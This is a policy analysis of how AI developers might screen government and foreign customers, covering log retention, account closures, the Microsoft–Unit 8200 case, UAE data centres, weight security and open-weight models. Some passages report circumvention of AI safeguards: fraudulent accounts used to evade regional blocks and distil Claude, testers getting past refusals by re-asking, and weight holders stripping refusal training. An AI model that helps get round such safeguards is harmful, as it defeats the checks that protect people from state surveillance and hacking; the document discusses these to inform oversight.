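| Limits for each customer | Number of phones, countries, blocked targets | Choice of model, filters, volume, permitted exceptions |
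| Stopping the service | Remote shutdown that the customer can't reverse | Closing the account |

NSO Group had most of these powers in some form, though it has stressed how little a private company can demand of a government. It sets up each customer's system to match the contract and the Israeli export licence, in a part of the software that the customer can't reach. It was also introducing a statement in which operators name the law and the authority behind each installation. AI developers could copy both ideas. They could give a ministry's passport office an account that only translates documents, and require a police force to enter a warrant number before the model processes intercepted messages.

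NSO said it did not know whom its customers were targeting. A developer can have the equivalent knowledge, but only if it keeps and examines the prompts.

### Requests, users and resellers

With a hosted model, there is no shipment to license. If an answer can be controlled technology, as Just Security argues, every reply is a possible export. The exemption for published information often won't apply, because the model writes each reply for one person, not the public. Even if an expert needed only an hour to classify each answer, the 16 million exchanges in the Chinese campaigns described below would have taken 8,000 people a year.

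Officials could license the account instead, but they would then be approving requests that nobody has written yet. Automated filters can examine every request as it arrives, but they work best when a request is dangerous whoever sends it, such as one for a working exploit. They work less well on an instruction to group 5,000 messages by topic and mark the angry ones, which could come from a telephone company handling complaints or from a security service reading intercepted texts. Legal tests that depend on whether a product was designed for surveillance miss general-purpose models for much the same reason.

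The account holder may not be the user. Anthropic has seen misuse by people who stole credentials from its business customers, and a reseller may have thousands of users behind one account. Checks on who and where those users are can easily go wrong. Anthropic could not verify nationality in real time when the June 2026 order required it. *Claude封号简史* (袁, 2026), a Chinese history of Claude account closures, describes a user in mainland China who hid his location for more than a year, then lost his account because the system misclassified him as a minor.

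When a cloud company resells a model, it knows who is paying, but the developer knows best what misuse of the model looks like. According to InfoQ (2026), prompts and replies on Amazon's Bedrock service used to stay inside Amazon's systems, and the developers never saw them. Anthropic ended that arrangement for its newest models in June 2026. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Reportedly Moves Tightens Rules After Chinese Firms Bypass Claude Ban* lists Microsoft's Azure cloud among the routes by which Ant and ByteDance allegedly reached Claude.

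### Privacy terms that blind the developer

Many business customers want zero data retention, under which the developer does not store their prompts and replies. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that sophisticated misuse can be spread over many sessions and accounts, so a system that checks each request and then discards it can miss the pattern.

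Anthropic keeps prompts to its most capable models, and their replies, for at least 30 days by default, including when customers use the models through cloud companies. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists six such models, all versions of Fable and Mythos. Older models keep their previous terms, so a ministry eligible for those terms could sort messages with a slightly weaker model and leave Anthropic no record.

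Banks, hospitals and other regulated businesses found the 30-day rule hard to accept. Anthropic worked with more than 100 customers on an alternative, which it announced with Fable 5.1. Customers can store the data in their own cloud accounts. Anthropic's automated systems scan it and any warning goes to the customer, so no Anthropic employee has to look at the data. OpenAI had introduced a similar policy a month earlier, according to The Stack. While Anthropic builds the new system, some customers can use Fable with zero retention.

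This design is sensible for a bank that fears a thief or a rogue employee, but for an interior ministry it would recreate the problem NSO had with Pegasus, because the agency under suspicion would hold the log and receive the warning. Anthropic's description of the scheme doesn't exclude security agencies. Its examples of what the scans look for are cyberattacks, biological weapons and stolen credentials, and it doesn't mention the surveillance of dissidents. Anthropic's usage policy and real-time filters still apply to these customers, so Anthropic would still have some ability to detect misuse.

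The privacy argument for keeping no logs is strong, though. A lawyer who uses a model to organise testimony from torture victims has good reason to want no log, since a court or agency in the developer's own country could demand it. A developer could offer zero retention to lawyers and hospitals and refuse it to police, but it would have to know who each customer was, and some repressive agencies would no doubt misrepresent themselves when they applied.

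### Accounts linked to states

OpenAI has published reports since 2024 on accounts that it closed for abuse, and had disrupted more than 40 networks by October 2025, according to Parameter. Many of these were ordinary scams or hacking groups, but some users appeared to work for a state:

- In October 2025, OpenAI's *PRC-linked abuse* (2025) described accounts apparently linked to Chinese government bodies. Their users had sought help with planning surveillance, profiling people and researching critics.
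- In February 2026, OpenAI closed accounts linked to Chinese law enforcement and to influence operations, including a smear campaign against Japan's prime minister, as NTD's *From Dating Scams to Fake Lawyers* reported. In one case, OpenAI's investigators found online activity that matched some of what a user had described, aimed at dissidents in China and abroad (OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) gives the details).
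- In June 2026, OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) covered two clusters of accounts, probably from China, that had used ChatGPT for covert influence work.

OpenAI does not support access from China, but its country list did not keep these users out. Monitoring caught them later, and nobody outside the company can tell how many others it missed. The users it caught may have been unusually careless. Some of the June accounts had asked ChatGPT to polish internal work reports, which investigators could read to learn how the operation protected itself (OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026)). An agency that wrote its own reports would have been harder to find.

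A developer can sometimes recognise misuse without knowing where the user is. In June 2025, OpenAI closed accounts whose behaviour resembled North Korean schemes to win remote IT jobs by deception. OpenAI acknowledged in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) that it could not determine the users' locations or nationalities. Some people connected to the schemes may have been in the United States, and a country check would have let them through.

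Losing one account may not hinder a state agency much. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) observes that such operators may use different AI models at different stages of their work. If one company bans them, they can move to a competitor or to an open-weight model that no one can switch off.

### Barred users in large numbers

The best figures on the evasion of regional blocks come from Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), which accuses the Chinese labs DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude and train their own models on the results. It attributes over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and about 150,000 to DeepSeek. One reselling network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once.

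Anthropic identified the labs from network addresses, data attached to the requests and, in some cases, reports from other companies that had seen the same actors. It noticed MiniMax's campaign while the campaign was still running, but did not publish how long any of the campaigns had run before it noticed them. It responded by adding new detection tools, tightening checks on the types of account the labs had exploited most often, and exchanging technical evidence with other labs and cloud companies.

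Anthropic has a commercial interest in this accusation, and used it to argue for controls on chips. But OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had got round its restrictions too, according to a separate Just Security article. Even after the February measures, Anthropic accused entities affiliated with Alibaba of another very large campaign in mid-June, according to The News International's *Anthropic closes loopholes allowing Chinese access to Claude AI* (2026).

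Ordinary customers in China openly buy access to American models. *중국의 토큰 그레이마켓...미국AI 정가 10%에 판매* (안, 2026), relaying a report by The Information, describes a Beijing office building where six of about thirty tenants sold this access. The headline price was a tenth of the official one, so a regional block mostly inconveniences people who follow the rules.

Anthropic closed 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, for all kinds of violation. Users appealed in 398,000 cases and won 42,000 of them, according to 袁. Anthropic reversed about 11% of the contested closures, but under 0.4% of all closures. The true error rate is probably between these figures, since many innocent users never appeal and many of the appeals come from guilty users.

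Enforcement also costs money. In its securities filing, Anthropic estimated that customers who broke its rules had provided 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 (EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026)). On revenue of about $33 billion, that is $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. The estimate shows that Anthropic does find violators who pay well, but also how much a developer can earn from them before finding them.

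### Microsoft and the Israeli military

The users in these cases mostly came from places the developer did not serve. An approved state customer is a harder test, which Microsoft faced in 2025.

On August 6, 2025, the Guardian, working with the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, the Israeli military's signals intelligence unit, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud. It reported that the system had been running since 2022. Microsoft's terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians. In May, after press reports and staff protests, the company had said its reviews found no evidence that the Israeli military had used Azure or Microsoft's AI to harm people in Gaza.

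On August 15, after the Guardian's article, Microsoft (2025) announced that it had hired the law firm Covington & Burling to investigate, with technical help from a consultancy. The investigators worked from Microsoft's own business records, such as its accounts and internal messages, without reading the military's files. These records showed how much storage the ministry was using in the Netherlands and that it was using AI services. Windows Central's *Microsoft moves to block Israeli military from using some Azure cloud* reported that Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, thanked the Guardian because its sources had information that Microsoft "could not access in light of our customer privacy commitments".

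Smith (2025) told Microsoft staff on September 25, in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, that the company had disabled some services to a unit of the Israeli defence ministry, including particular cloud storage and AI subscriptions. Smith wrote that the evidence supported "elements" of the Guardian's report, a narrower finding than some news reports suggested. Microsoft continued to provide other services to Israel, including cybersecurity.

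The cut-off came 50 days after the article and about three years after the system reportedly started. It was too late to stop the unit from keeping the recordings. The Guardian reported that the data had left the Dutch data centre within days of its first article, and intelligence sources said that the unit planned to move it to Amazon's cloud, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Amazon did not respond to the newspaper. The EFF, a digital rights group, wrote to Amazon and Google about similar concerns and got no substantive answer.

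Microsoft's contract and its ability to switch off services worked once the company knew what was happening. Its monitoring failed because it had promised not to look at customers' data. Microsoft could use usage records to confirm the story after journalists reported it. Those records might also have raised questions earlier, since Microsoft knew that its customer was an intelligence service and could see that it was storing a great deal of data. But the amount of data alone would not have revealed whose calls the unit had recorded.

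A governance score would have been little help here. V-Dem and Freedom House rate Israel separately from the Palestinian territories, so Israel's score mostly reflects how it treats its own citizens. The people under surveillance live partly under Israeli military rule and can't vote in Israeli elections. A developer would need to know whether oversight of the customer protects the people the customer watches.

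In June 2026 Microsoft announced stricter human rights checks on its contracts with security agencies around the world, and new channels for employees to report concerns (אדלסון, 2026, in *אחרי הסערה סביב צה"ל ו-8200*). Microsoft could already switch off a customer at any time, but it decided that it also needed to judge such customers more carefully before signing contracts with them.

### Know-your-customer rules

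Know-your-customer rules require banks to verify who opens an account and who ultimately owns it, and to report suspicious transactions. Several proposals would extend similar duties to companies that rent out computing power. In 2023 the researchers Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed that cloud providers identify customers who buy enough computing power to train the most advanced models, and report high-risk ones to the government. Almost all other customers buy less than that and would be exempt.

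The US Commerce Department proposed a broader rule in January 2024. It would have required American cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers, make foreign resellers do the same, and report foreigners who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. The department could also have restricted accounts from an entire country if many people there used American cloud services for malicious hacking. That would have been a judgement about a jurisdiction based on hacking rather than on its courts. In January 2025, before the department had issued a final rule, President Trump revoked the executive order behind the reporting duty.

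Neither proposal was mainly about people who use a finished model. The nearest rule for them is OpenAI's new approval requirement for intermediaries.

Privacy is the most serious objection to applying such rules to everyone. A developer would hold identity documents alongside a record of what each person asked, and a thief or a government could obtain both. An outside company could do the check instead, tell the developer only whether the person passed, and delete the documents. That would reduce the danger without removing it, since the outside company could also be hacked or receive a court order. Developers could protect privacy further by leaving weaker models and small accounts open to people who don't want to identify themselves, such as journalists in police states.

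The rules would also cost money, which would burden small resellers more than large developers. A threshold would help here too, as long as customers could not avoid it by splitting their use among many accounts. The rules would exclude people who have no official proof of identity, roughly 800 million by the World Bank's estimate, and people whose passports make nervous reviewers refuse them. A university or employer could vouch for some of them, but those without either would probably have to use a weaker model.

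Identity checks would help somewhat by making it more expensive to run 20,000 accounts, but a determined lab could still borrow or buy real people's identities. The checks would do much less about an interior ministry, which would give its real name and pass.

### Which controls can replace a judgement about the country

The expected damage from approving a customer is, very roughly, the chance that it misuses the model, multiplied by the harm it does each day and the number of days before someone stops it. Assessing the country and the customer reduces the chance of misuse, filters reduce the daily harm, and monitoring reduces the number of days.

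Suppose a hospital has a 0.5% chance of misusing a model and the developer would notice within 10 days, while an interior ministry has a 20% chance and keeps its own logs, so that nobody notices for 1,000 days. If the daily harm is the same, the expected damage from the ministry is 4,000 times as great. These figures are invented, but 1,000 days is close to how long the Israeli system had reportedly been running. If the developer can monitor the hospital's account, it needs to know very little about the hospital's government. It needs to know more about the ministry's government because it can't monitor the ministry's use in the same way.

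| Control | Can replace a country judgement for | Can't replace it for |
|---|---|---|
| Stored logs and pattern detection | Ordinary customers whose use the developer can examine | Agencies that hold their own logs, or whose abuse looks like normal police work |
| Closing the account | Harm that builds up over weeks | Harm from a single answer, or from data the customer already has |
| Filters and limits for each customer | Requests that are dangerous whoever sends them | Tasks that are harmless for one customer and abusive for another |
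| Identity checks | Shell companies and some resale | A state agency that gives its real name |
| Location and nationality checks | Very little, since users evade them | Nearly everything |

Compelled access is mostly missing from this table because a developer's controls have little effect on it. If the security police order a hospital to search its admissions for injured protesters, the request comes from an authorized account in the right building and looks like hospital work. The developer may or may not notice an odd query. The developer still has to study the country's laws and courts to estimate how likely such an order is.

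## What carries over to weights that leave the developer's control?

A developer can read logs, add filters and close accounts because it runs the model. If it gives an interior ministry a copy of the weights, it loses all three powers. It must then rely on what it learned about the ministry before delivery, and on whatever a licence or contract can make the ministry do afterwards.

### Why weights are harder to license than spyware or chips

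A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. A copy works exactly as well as the original, and copying leaves the original in place.

A model needs no updates or connection to its developer to keep sorting messages as well as it did when it arrived. Spyware customers usually still need the seller, because phone makers keep fixing the flaws that spyware exploits and the customer needs a steady supply of new ones. NSO could also shut down a customer's system remotely. A smuggled chip can be in only one data centre at a time, and it eventually fails.

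The ministry would still need chips to run the model, and governments can restrict those, but that obstacle shrinks quickly. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a collection of research findings, includes a 2025 estimate that models small enough to run on consumer graphics cards match frontier performance within a year.

The customer can also remove the safeguards built into the model. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, someone who holds the weights can often easily reverse refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests. When one open-weight model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, occasionally refused hacking tasks, the institute's testers got past the refusals by asking a few more times, without needing to reverse the training.

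### End-use checks on a file

A check after delivery is most informative when an inspector can count and reach the item, the host cooperates, and the buyer would lose something from a bad result.

Inspectors have no useful way to count copies of a model's weights. An inspector could confirm that the ministry's server holds the right file by computing its digital fingerprint, a short number that changes if the file does. But the fingerprint would match however many copies the ministry had made.

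Access is harder too, because the inspector would have to search every computer and drive the ministry controls. SIPRI notes that enforcing controls on electronic transfers depends on specialised audits using digital forensics. A government can impose such an audit on an exporter in its own territory, but a foreign interior ministry would almost certainly refuse one. Even a ministry that agreed could hide a drive from the inspector.

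Even a cooperative, honest ministry can't prove that no other copy of the weights exists, and a dishonest one could make copies and still truthfully report that the original is in place. Cooperation would help more with learning how the model is used, since the ministry could log its prompts and let an outside auditor read them. But the auditor would see only the prompts sent to the copy that the ministry admits to having.

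The threat of consequences works better. A developer can't take back a model, but it can refuse to supply the next one, and a customer stuck with an old model falls behind within months, whereas an army can use the same missile for decades. The threat matters to a research institute that wants the best model available, but much less to a ministry that only wants to sort intercepted messages, if its current model can do that well enough.

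### The campus in Abu Dhabi

In-country hosting is a compromise between API access and transferring the weights, and it puts the weights within reach of the local police. The most ambitious example is in the United Arab Emirates, where the American and Emirati presidents unveiled plans for a 5-gigawatt AI campus in May 2025.

According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), the Emirati company G42 will build the campus and operate it in partnership with US companies. The computing power is reserved for large American cloud companies and approved cloud providers. The first phase is a 1-gigawatt cluster called Stargate UAE. Its operators are OpenAI and Oracle, according to *Global tech alliance launches Stargate UAE* (2025) on the UAE president's website, mohamedbinzayed.ae.

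Compelled access is a more serious risk with G42 than with an ordinary landlord because Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, who controls the company, is also the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother. In many countries a developer could hope that its landlord would contest a secret order from the security services, but G42 and the UAE's security services answer to the same man. The state also has a record of hacking. In 2021 three former US intelligence and military operatives settled charges that they had provided hacking services to the Emirati government through a local company.

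The published conditions mostly concern China and diversion. The UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). It also promised measures against diversion and stricter checks, worked out with Washington, on who uses the computing power. The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* cites the country's January 2026 entry into Pax Silica, a US economic security initiative, as a sign that it is trusted. These are reasons for Washington to trust the UAE as a partner, but they barely address what Emirati agencies may do to people in the Emirates. Those agencies include the police, and Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, has said that the finished cluster could connect every UAE government agency to the most advanced models.

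War has since changed the plans. In March 2026 Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain, and in April Iran's armed forces named Stargate UAE as a potential target. The Straits Times carried a Reuters report in September that the rest of the campus will probably become a network of sites across the country, some of them underground. Officials were considering putting the most sensitive facilities, such as those holding military data, inside mountains. G42 said that work was progressing as planned. Spreading out the sites should help protect them from missiles, but it also gives the operators more buildings to guard against theft.

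### Microsoft, G42 and what remains unpublished

Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in April 2024. The two companies also signed an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement, which despite its name is a contract between them that they drafted in consultation with both governments. Microsoft says the agreement holds both companies to US standards or better in several areas, including cybersecurity, physical security, technology transfer, responsible AI and knowing their customers. Microsoft's *Another important step in advancing responsible AI to serve the world* (2024) adds that a joint compliance committee meets every quarter, and that G42 does no business with anyone on the US government's combined list of restricted parties.

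From the beginning, Microsoft considered exporting weights. Its president, Brad Smith, told Reuters in May 2024 that this could happen in a second phase of its UAE deal (The Japan Times, 2024). One idea was to keep the chips and weights in a "vault within a vault", a physically separate part of a data centre with restricted entry (Free Malaysia Today, *Microsoft’s UAE deal could transfer key US chips, AI tech abroad*, 2024).

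By November 2025 Microsoft had chips in the UAE equivalent to 21,500 of Nvidia's older A100s and licences to ship the equivalent of 60,400 more. It was using the chips already there to "provide access" to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and others, but some developers' weights may not have been on them, since some requests could have gone to servers abroad. Middle East AI News' *OpenAI now offers inference residency to UAE enterprise users* reports that a newer OpenAI service lets eligible business and education customers have their prompts processed only on chips inside the country, so the weights of the models they use must be there too.

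| | Stargate UAE | Microsoft's UAE data centres |
|---|---|---|
| Who runs the servers | OpenAI and Oracle, in a cluster built by G42 | Microsoft |
| Where the weights are | On site, once the cluster runs closed models | On site for any model that runs on local chips |
| Known conditions | Approved cloud providers only, checks on users, measures against diversion | Chip export licences and the assurance agreement |
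| Not public | Who holds the encryption keys, and who can enter the server halls | The text of the agreement and the licence terms |

US law keeps export licences confidential, so outsiders can't see the "stringent technology safeguards" that Microsoft says it accepted. In its account of the assurance agreement, Microsoft doesn't name an outside auditor or say what would happen if G42 breached it. CSET's *U.S. AI Statecraft*, a study of American deals in the Gulf by a Georgetown University research centre, found significant gaps in governance and oversight. Some secrecy is reasonable because a detailed security plan would help a thief, but disclosing the auditor's name and the penalties for a breach would not.

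The US government has leverage over the UAE through chips. *The United Arab Emirates' AI Ambitions*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, found that G42 wanted to build 10 to 100 times more data centre capacity than its agreement with Microsoft provided for. As long as G42 needs more chips, the Emirati government has a strong reason not to seize anyone's weights. That leverage will weaken once the campus has most of its chips.

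### Isolated deployments for governments

Sellers use "sovereign" loosely to mean that data stays in the country, that a local company helps run the service, or that the servers have no connection to the outside world. In March 2025 the Department of Government Enablement – Abu Dhabi (2025) announced a sovereign cloud for the emirate's government, supplied by Microsoft and Core42, a G42 company. Microsoft may keep some control through its part in such a service, depending on terms that outsiders can't see.

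An isolated deployment leaves the developer much less control. Since 2025 Google has sold its Gemini models on servers that can sit in a customer's own building without an internet connection, and in 2024 Microsoft put an OpenAI model on an isolated network for US intelligence agencies. An agency with secret files has a legitimate reason to want this, but the seller can't watch the prompts, update the filters remotely or close the account. The arrangement is still safer than handing over the weights, because sealed machines and visits by the seller's technicians make them harder to copy.

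A developer should still judge the customer almost as strictly as if it were handing over the weights, because most customers will be military, police or intelligence bodies. For these customers, a country's governance is the best evidence of how they will use a model, and misuse by them would do the most harm.

### How well guarded the weights must be

The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, proposed the best-known scale of weight security in its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*. Each level describes the attacker that a developer's defences should be able to stop.

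| Level | Attacker it should stop | Attacker's rough resources |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | An amateur | One person, several days |
| SL2 | A skilled professional looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks |
| SL3 | A criminal gang or a dishonest employee | About 10 people and up to $1 million |
| SL4 | A routine operation by a leading state agency | About 100 people and up to $10 million |
| SL5 | A top-priority operation by the most capable states | About 1,000 people and up to $1 billion |

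Of RAND's security levels, only SL4 and SL5 are meant to resist a state, and RAND expected SL5 to take years of work and help from national security agencies. In May 2025 Anthropic adopted a stricter security standard for its strongest model, but the standard was not meant to stop state programmes that specifically target the company.

Hosting weights abroad raises the security level a developer needs. A foreign spy agency attacking a data centre in Virginia has to get in from outside, while a host state can send police, order the power company to cut the supply or detain an engineer. Even a site built to SL4 may fail to protect the weights from a host state determined to get them. OpenAI describes its protection of models in partner countries as a framework covering information security, governance and physical infrastructure, which could be true of any level from SL2 upwards. Customers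 would learn far more if a developer named the level and had an outsider test it. No US rule now requires developers to reach a particular level, since the government never enforced the diffusion rule's storage standards.

### Technical ways to keep control abroad

**Encrypted execution.** Confidential computing keeps the weights encrypted except inside a protected part of the processor. The hardware first produces a signed report of what it is running, called an attestation, and the developer releases the decryption key only if the report passes its checks. The data centre's operators see only encrypted data. In 2024 weights could not be encrypted while in use, according to Free Malaysia Today, and Smith thought the promising approaches were at least a year away. Nvidia now offers the feature on its main data-centre chips. OpenAI calls confidential computing promising but says that making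 such measures work at the scale of advanced AI will take research and investment.

Confidential computing protects well against a sudden raid, because police who unplug a server lose the keys held in its memory, but less well against a host with time to tamper with the hardware. In October 2025, university researchers extracted the secrets behind attestation by attaching equipment that cost under $1,000 to a server's memory. Intel and AMD, whose processors they attacked, don't count this kind of physical tampering among the threats the feature should stop.

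**Expiring authorisation.** A chip could require a new licence every few months and slow down without one. Burga suggests cutting the speed at which unlicensed chips exchange data, which would cripple the largest jobs. The seller could deliver the renewal code offline, so the method would suit an isolated network. He expects many features of this kind to need years of research. The licence restricts only the chip, so anyone who extracts the weights can run them on chips that need no licence.

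Under split custody, two parties could each hold half of a key, so that neither G42 nor a single bribed OpenAI engineer could unlock the weights alone. A more ambitious version keeps part of the model on the developer's home servers, while the foreign data centre does most of the computing. The developer can end the service by switching off its part. Each request takes longer, and the method can't work on an isolated network. A customer who watches enough traffic might train a substitute for the missing part. No company is publicly known to run a leading model abroad this way.

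Since 2016 the US Bureau of Industry and Security has exempted sensitive data from its normal restrictions if the owner encrypts it to a high standard. Similar reasoning could justify storing encrypted weights abroad, but it leaves open how to treat weights that a foreign data centre decrypts to run the model.

### Open weights and the decision to publish

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download them, including a hospital, an interior ministry or an embargoed state. No one has to apply for access, so the developer's only decision is whether to publish, and that depends on what anyone could do with the model.

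Publishing a model's weights has considerable benefits. AISI lists private hosting, adapting the model to particular tasks, and having a version that no provider can change or withdraw. It also concludes that publishing a model with dangerous capabilities creates a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse. Epoch AI gave an example in October 2026. GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, took security fixes that Firefox's makers had published but not yet shipped and turned them into working one-click exploits for six releases, at about $1,000 each.

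A government that wants to influence whether a developer publishes a model's weights has to test the model first. CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, finished assessing Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on July 8, 2026, 22 days after the weights came out. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on July 16 and planned to publish its weights by July 27. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared before the weights were published, and found the model significantly below the most recent frontier models in hacking ability. If the model had matched them, UK AISI and CAISI could only have asked Moonshot to wait. The United States debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). A ban would have been hard to enforce against Chinese developers, who publish the strongest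 open models.

### How long a refusal matters

Refusing a customer denies it a capability only until an equally good open model appears. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures this lag as the time since a publicly available closed model first reached the best open model's score. On December 3, 2026, the lag was 93 days. Other estimates are somewhat longer.

| What was compared | Open models' lag | Source |
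|---|---|---|
| General ability, best open model | 93 days | Raschka, December 2026 |
| General ability, best American open model | 177 days | Raschka, December 2026 |
| General ability, average since January 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI, May 2026 |
| Length of task a model can complete | About 4.4 months | Mozilla, September 2026 |
| Hacking ability | 4 to 7 months | AISI, mid-2026 |
| Hacking ability | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI, October 2026 |

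The lag could be longer for the most dangerous abilities. AISI warns that its figures don't predict whether open models will match the recent jump made by Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The comparisons also leave out labs' private models.

The lag of open models hardly matters for an interior ministry that wants to sort messages, because they can already do that work. Refusing the ministry keeps the developer from taking part but doesn't prevent the surveillance. For hacking, six months can matter a great deal, because defenders can use the time to repair their systems if they have access themselves. ENISA waited nearly two months for Mythos Preview, which used up close to a third of a six-month lead.

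The lag also limits how much extra harm a transfer can do. The invented figures used earlier for API customers were a 0.5% chance of misuse for the hospital and 20% for the ministry. Suppose an equal open model appears after 120 days. If the hospital has an API account, the developer stops any misuse within 10 days. If it has its own copy, misuse can continue for all 120 days, so the expected damage is 12 times as great. The expected damage from the ministry's copy is 40 times that from the hospital's, entirely because the ministry is more likely to misuse it, and the developer has to judge that likelihood before delivery.

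A developer could adopt the diffusion rule's exemption and give customers who insist on a copy of the weights only a model weaker than the best open-weight one. A hospital that fears a foreign government will switch off its software would get a model a few months old, and a ministry that lied about its plans would gain little beyond what it could already download.

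## How would a screen built on this record work?

A developer could combine the better parts of existing practice into a single procedure. The table illustrates one, drawn from export licensing, spyware sales, aid vetting and AI companies' own rules. No company or government follows the whole sequence.

| Step | Borrowed from | Failure it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Identify the model's capability and the form of delivery | The diffusion rule, which exempted weights weaker than the best open model | The June 2026 order, which stopped foreigners from using Fable 5 even for harmless work |
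| 2. Apply legal bars and check ownership | Anthropic's ownership rule and the November 2026 chip rule | Sales to a subsidiary registered somewhere friendlier |
| 3. Rate the country separately for state misuse, diversion and compelled access | The State Department's questions for sellers of surveillance products | NSO's averaged score, in which low corruption could offset a lack of political freedom |
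| 4. Examine the agency or firm | Leahy vetting, which judges military units one by one | Poland, a well-rated democracy where Pegasus reached opposition figures |
| 5. Choose the form of delivery and the conditions | The limits NSO set for each customer | Microsoft's promise not to look at what an Israeli intelligence unit stored |
| 6. Fix triggers for review, suspension and exit | The American rule that cuts off aid after a coup | Governance scores that come out months after the events |
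| 7. Record the reasons and allow an appeal | Anthropic's appeals against closed accounts | The June 2026 order, which came without detailed written reasons |

Software can check every business customer against sanctions lists and look up the ratings of the customer's country. Staff would examine only the customers those checks flag, plus any that have police or military powers or want model weights, in-country hosting or a restricted model.

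### What the model adds, and who can't have it

The developer first compares its model with the best open-weight model. The comparison has to cover the model's most dangerous abilities as well as the customer's stated task, because a model supplied for translation may also be able to write exploits. If the customer could download an equally capable model, wrongly approving the customer does little extra harm.

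How a developer delivers a model matters as much as what the model can do. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) sorts such tools into four risk levels and would let developers publish only those at the lowest. A developer that offers a tool through an API can check users less strictly, as it would for a less risky tool, because it can monitor use and keep the safeguards in place.

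The screen checks for legal bars next because they are easy to check and leave no room for discretion. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) suggests matching customers against the US and UN sanctions lists. Matching names can miss a customer's owners, so the developer also has the customer declare its majority owners and anyone with the right to appoint its managers. A false declaration is grounds for closing the account, though closing it does little once the customer has the weights.

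### Rating the country, then examining the customer

Each country gets three ratings of low, medium or high, with the evidence and its date beside each one. Staff don't average the ratings, and they look into why when two indices disagree about a country.

Reviewers also need to be able to correct a rating by hand. NomoGaia's *Human Rights Risk Screen* (2026), a method for companies checking their suppliers, gives the example of a cleaning contractor based in Paris that works in Norway with staff from Nepal. A map of country risks would miss the risks in that arrangement. The equivalent for an AI developer is a security service in a well-rated country that mostly watches people in other countries. NSO's compliance staff could also adjust scores. Any adjustment needs a written reason, because otherwise changing the score becomes the easiest way to push a sale through.

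A country's rating determines how closely staff examine a customer and what conditions they set, but it is never enough by itself to refuse one. *Human Rights Assessment of the Software-as-a-Service Sector* (2022), which the business consultancy BSR prepared with seven software providers, argues that high-risk markets often gain most from software used for the public good, and that avoiding them en masse may not serve human rights. A police force should still be examined even if its country has a good rating. NSO Group's customers were all intelligence agencies, police and armies, yet in 2020–21 it approved about half of its potential sales without extra conditions, all of them in its lowest-risk countries.

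To examine a customer, a developer would find out who will use the model, what they can do to others and who can stop them. *A red line and oversight Framework for government AI contracts*, by a former Google DeepMind researcher, offers a useful test: whether the end user exercises coercive authority, such as surveillance or detention, whatever its official category. If a government wants a contract that permits "all lawful use", the developer would have to see the legal analysis behind that claim. The developer could also ask an interior ministry how many surveillance requests judges refused last year. An answer of "none" may mean that the ministry prepares its requests well, but a ministry that can't produce a number probably has little oversight.

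The customer's record matters because it makes some harm foreseeable. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, gives the example in its *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* of a company that sells software for monitoring workers. If the buyer has a record of unlawful union-busting and uses the software to find organisers, the seller has contributed to the harm. If a university buys the same software for a study and then secretly monitors its own staff, the seller has not contributed, because it had no reason to expect this of the university.

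### Conditions, triggers and reasons

A developer should deliver a model only in ways that let it see and stop the use it fears. The DeepMind researcher's framework applies this rule to government contracts. Work that involves choosing targets or profiling people would have to run on the company's own cloud, or on the customer's premises with a live connection that lets the company monitor and suspend the work. For isolated networks, the company would supply only models built for a single task, with other abilities removed as far as possible and a licence that expires after 12 months.

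The exception for isolated networks is too generous for an interior ministry. The researcher lists translation and speech-to-text among the permitted tasks, but a model that transcribes lectures will also transcribe intercepted phone calls, and nobody outside the ministry would know. If the ministry can copy the weights, the expiry date is also only a legal limit. *Beyond Training* (2026), a study of controls on running models, similarly concludes that regulators can use customer checks, rate limits and off-switches to bind a cooperative company on their own territory, but not a state that runs the model itself.

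The developer should write down in advance what will make it act:

- **Review:** a coup, emergency rule, a new security law, a change of owner, or a credible report of misuse from journalists or researchers.
- **Suspension:** a reasonable basis to believe that the customer has broken the terms. The DeepMind researcher would require the company to be able to suspend service within 72 hours, and to do so within 15 days if a customer obstructs monitoring.
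- **Exit:** confirmed serious misuse, or a customer that refuses to cooperate with an investigation.

Triggers work better if they rest on events anyone can observe, such as soldiers dissolving a parliament, than on labels that officials have to agree on. Officials can put off calling a takeover a coup, as they did over Niger.

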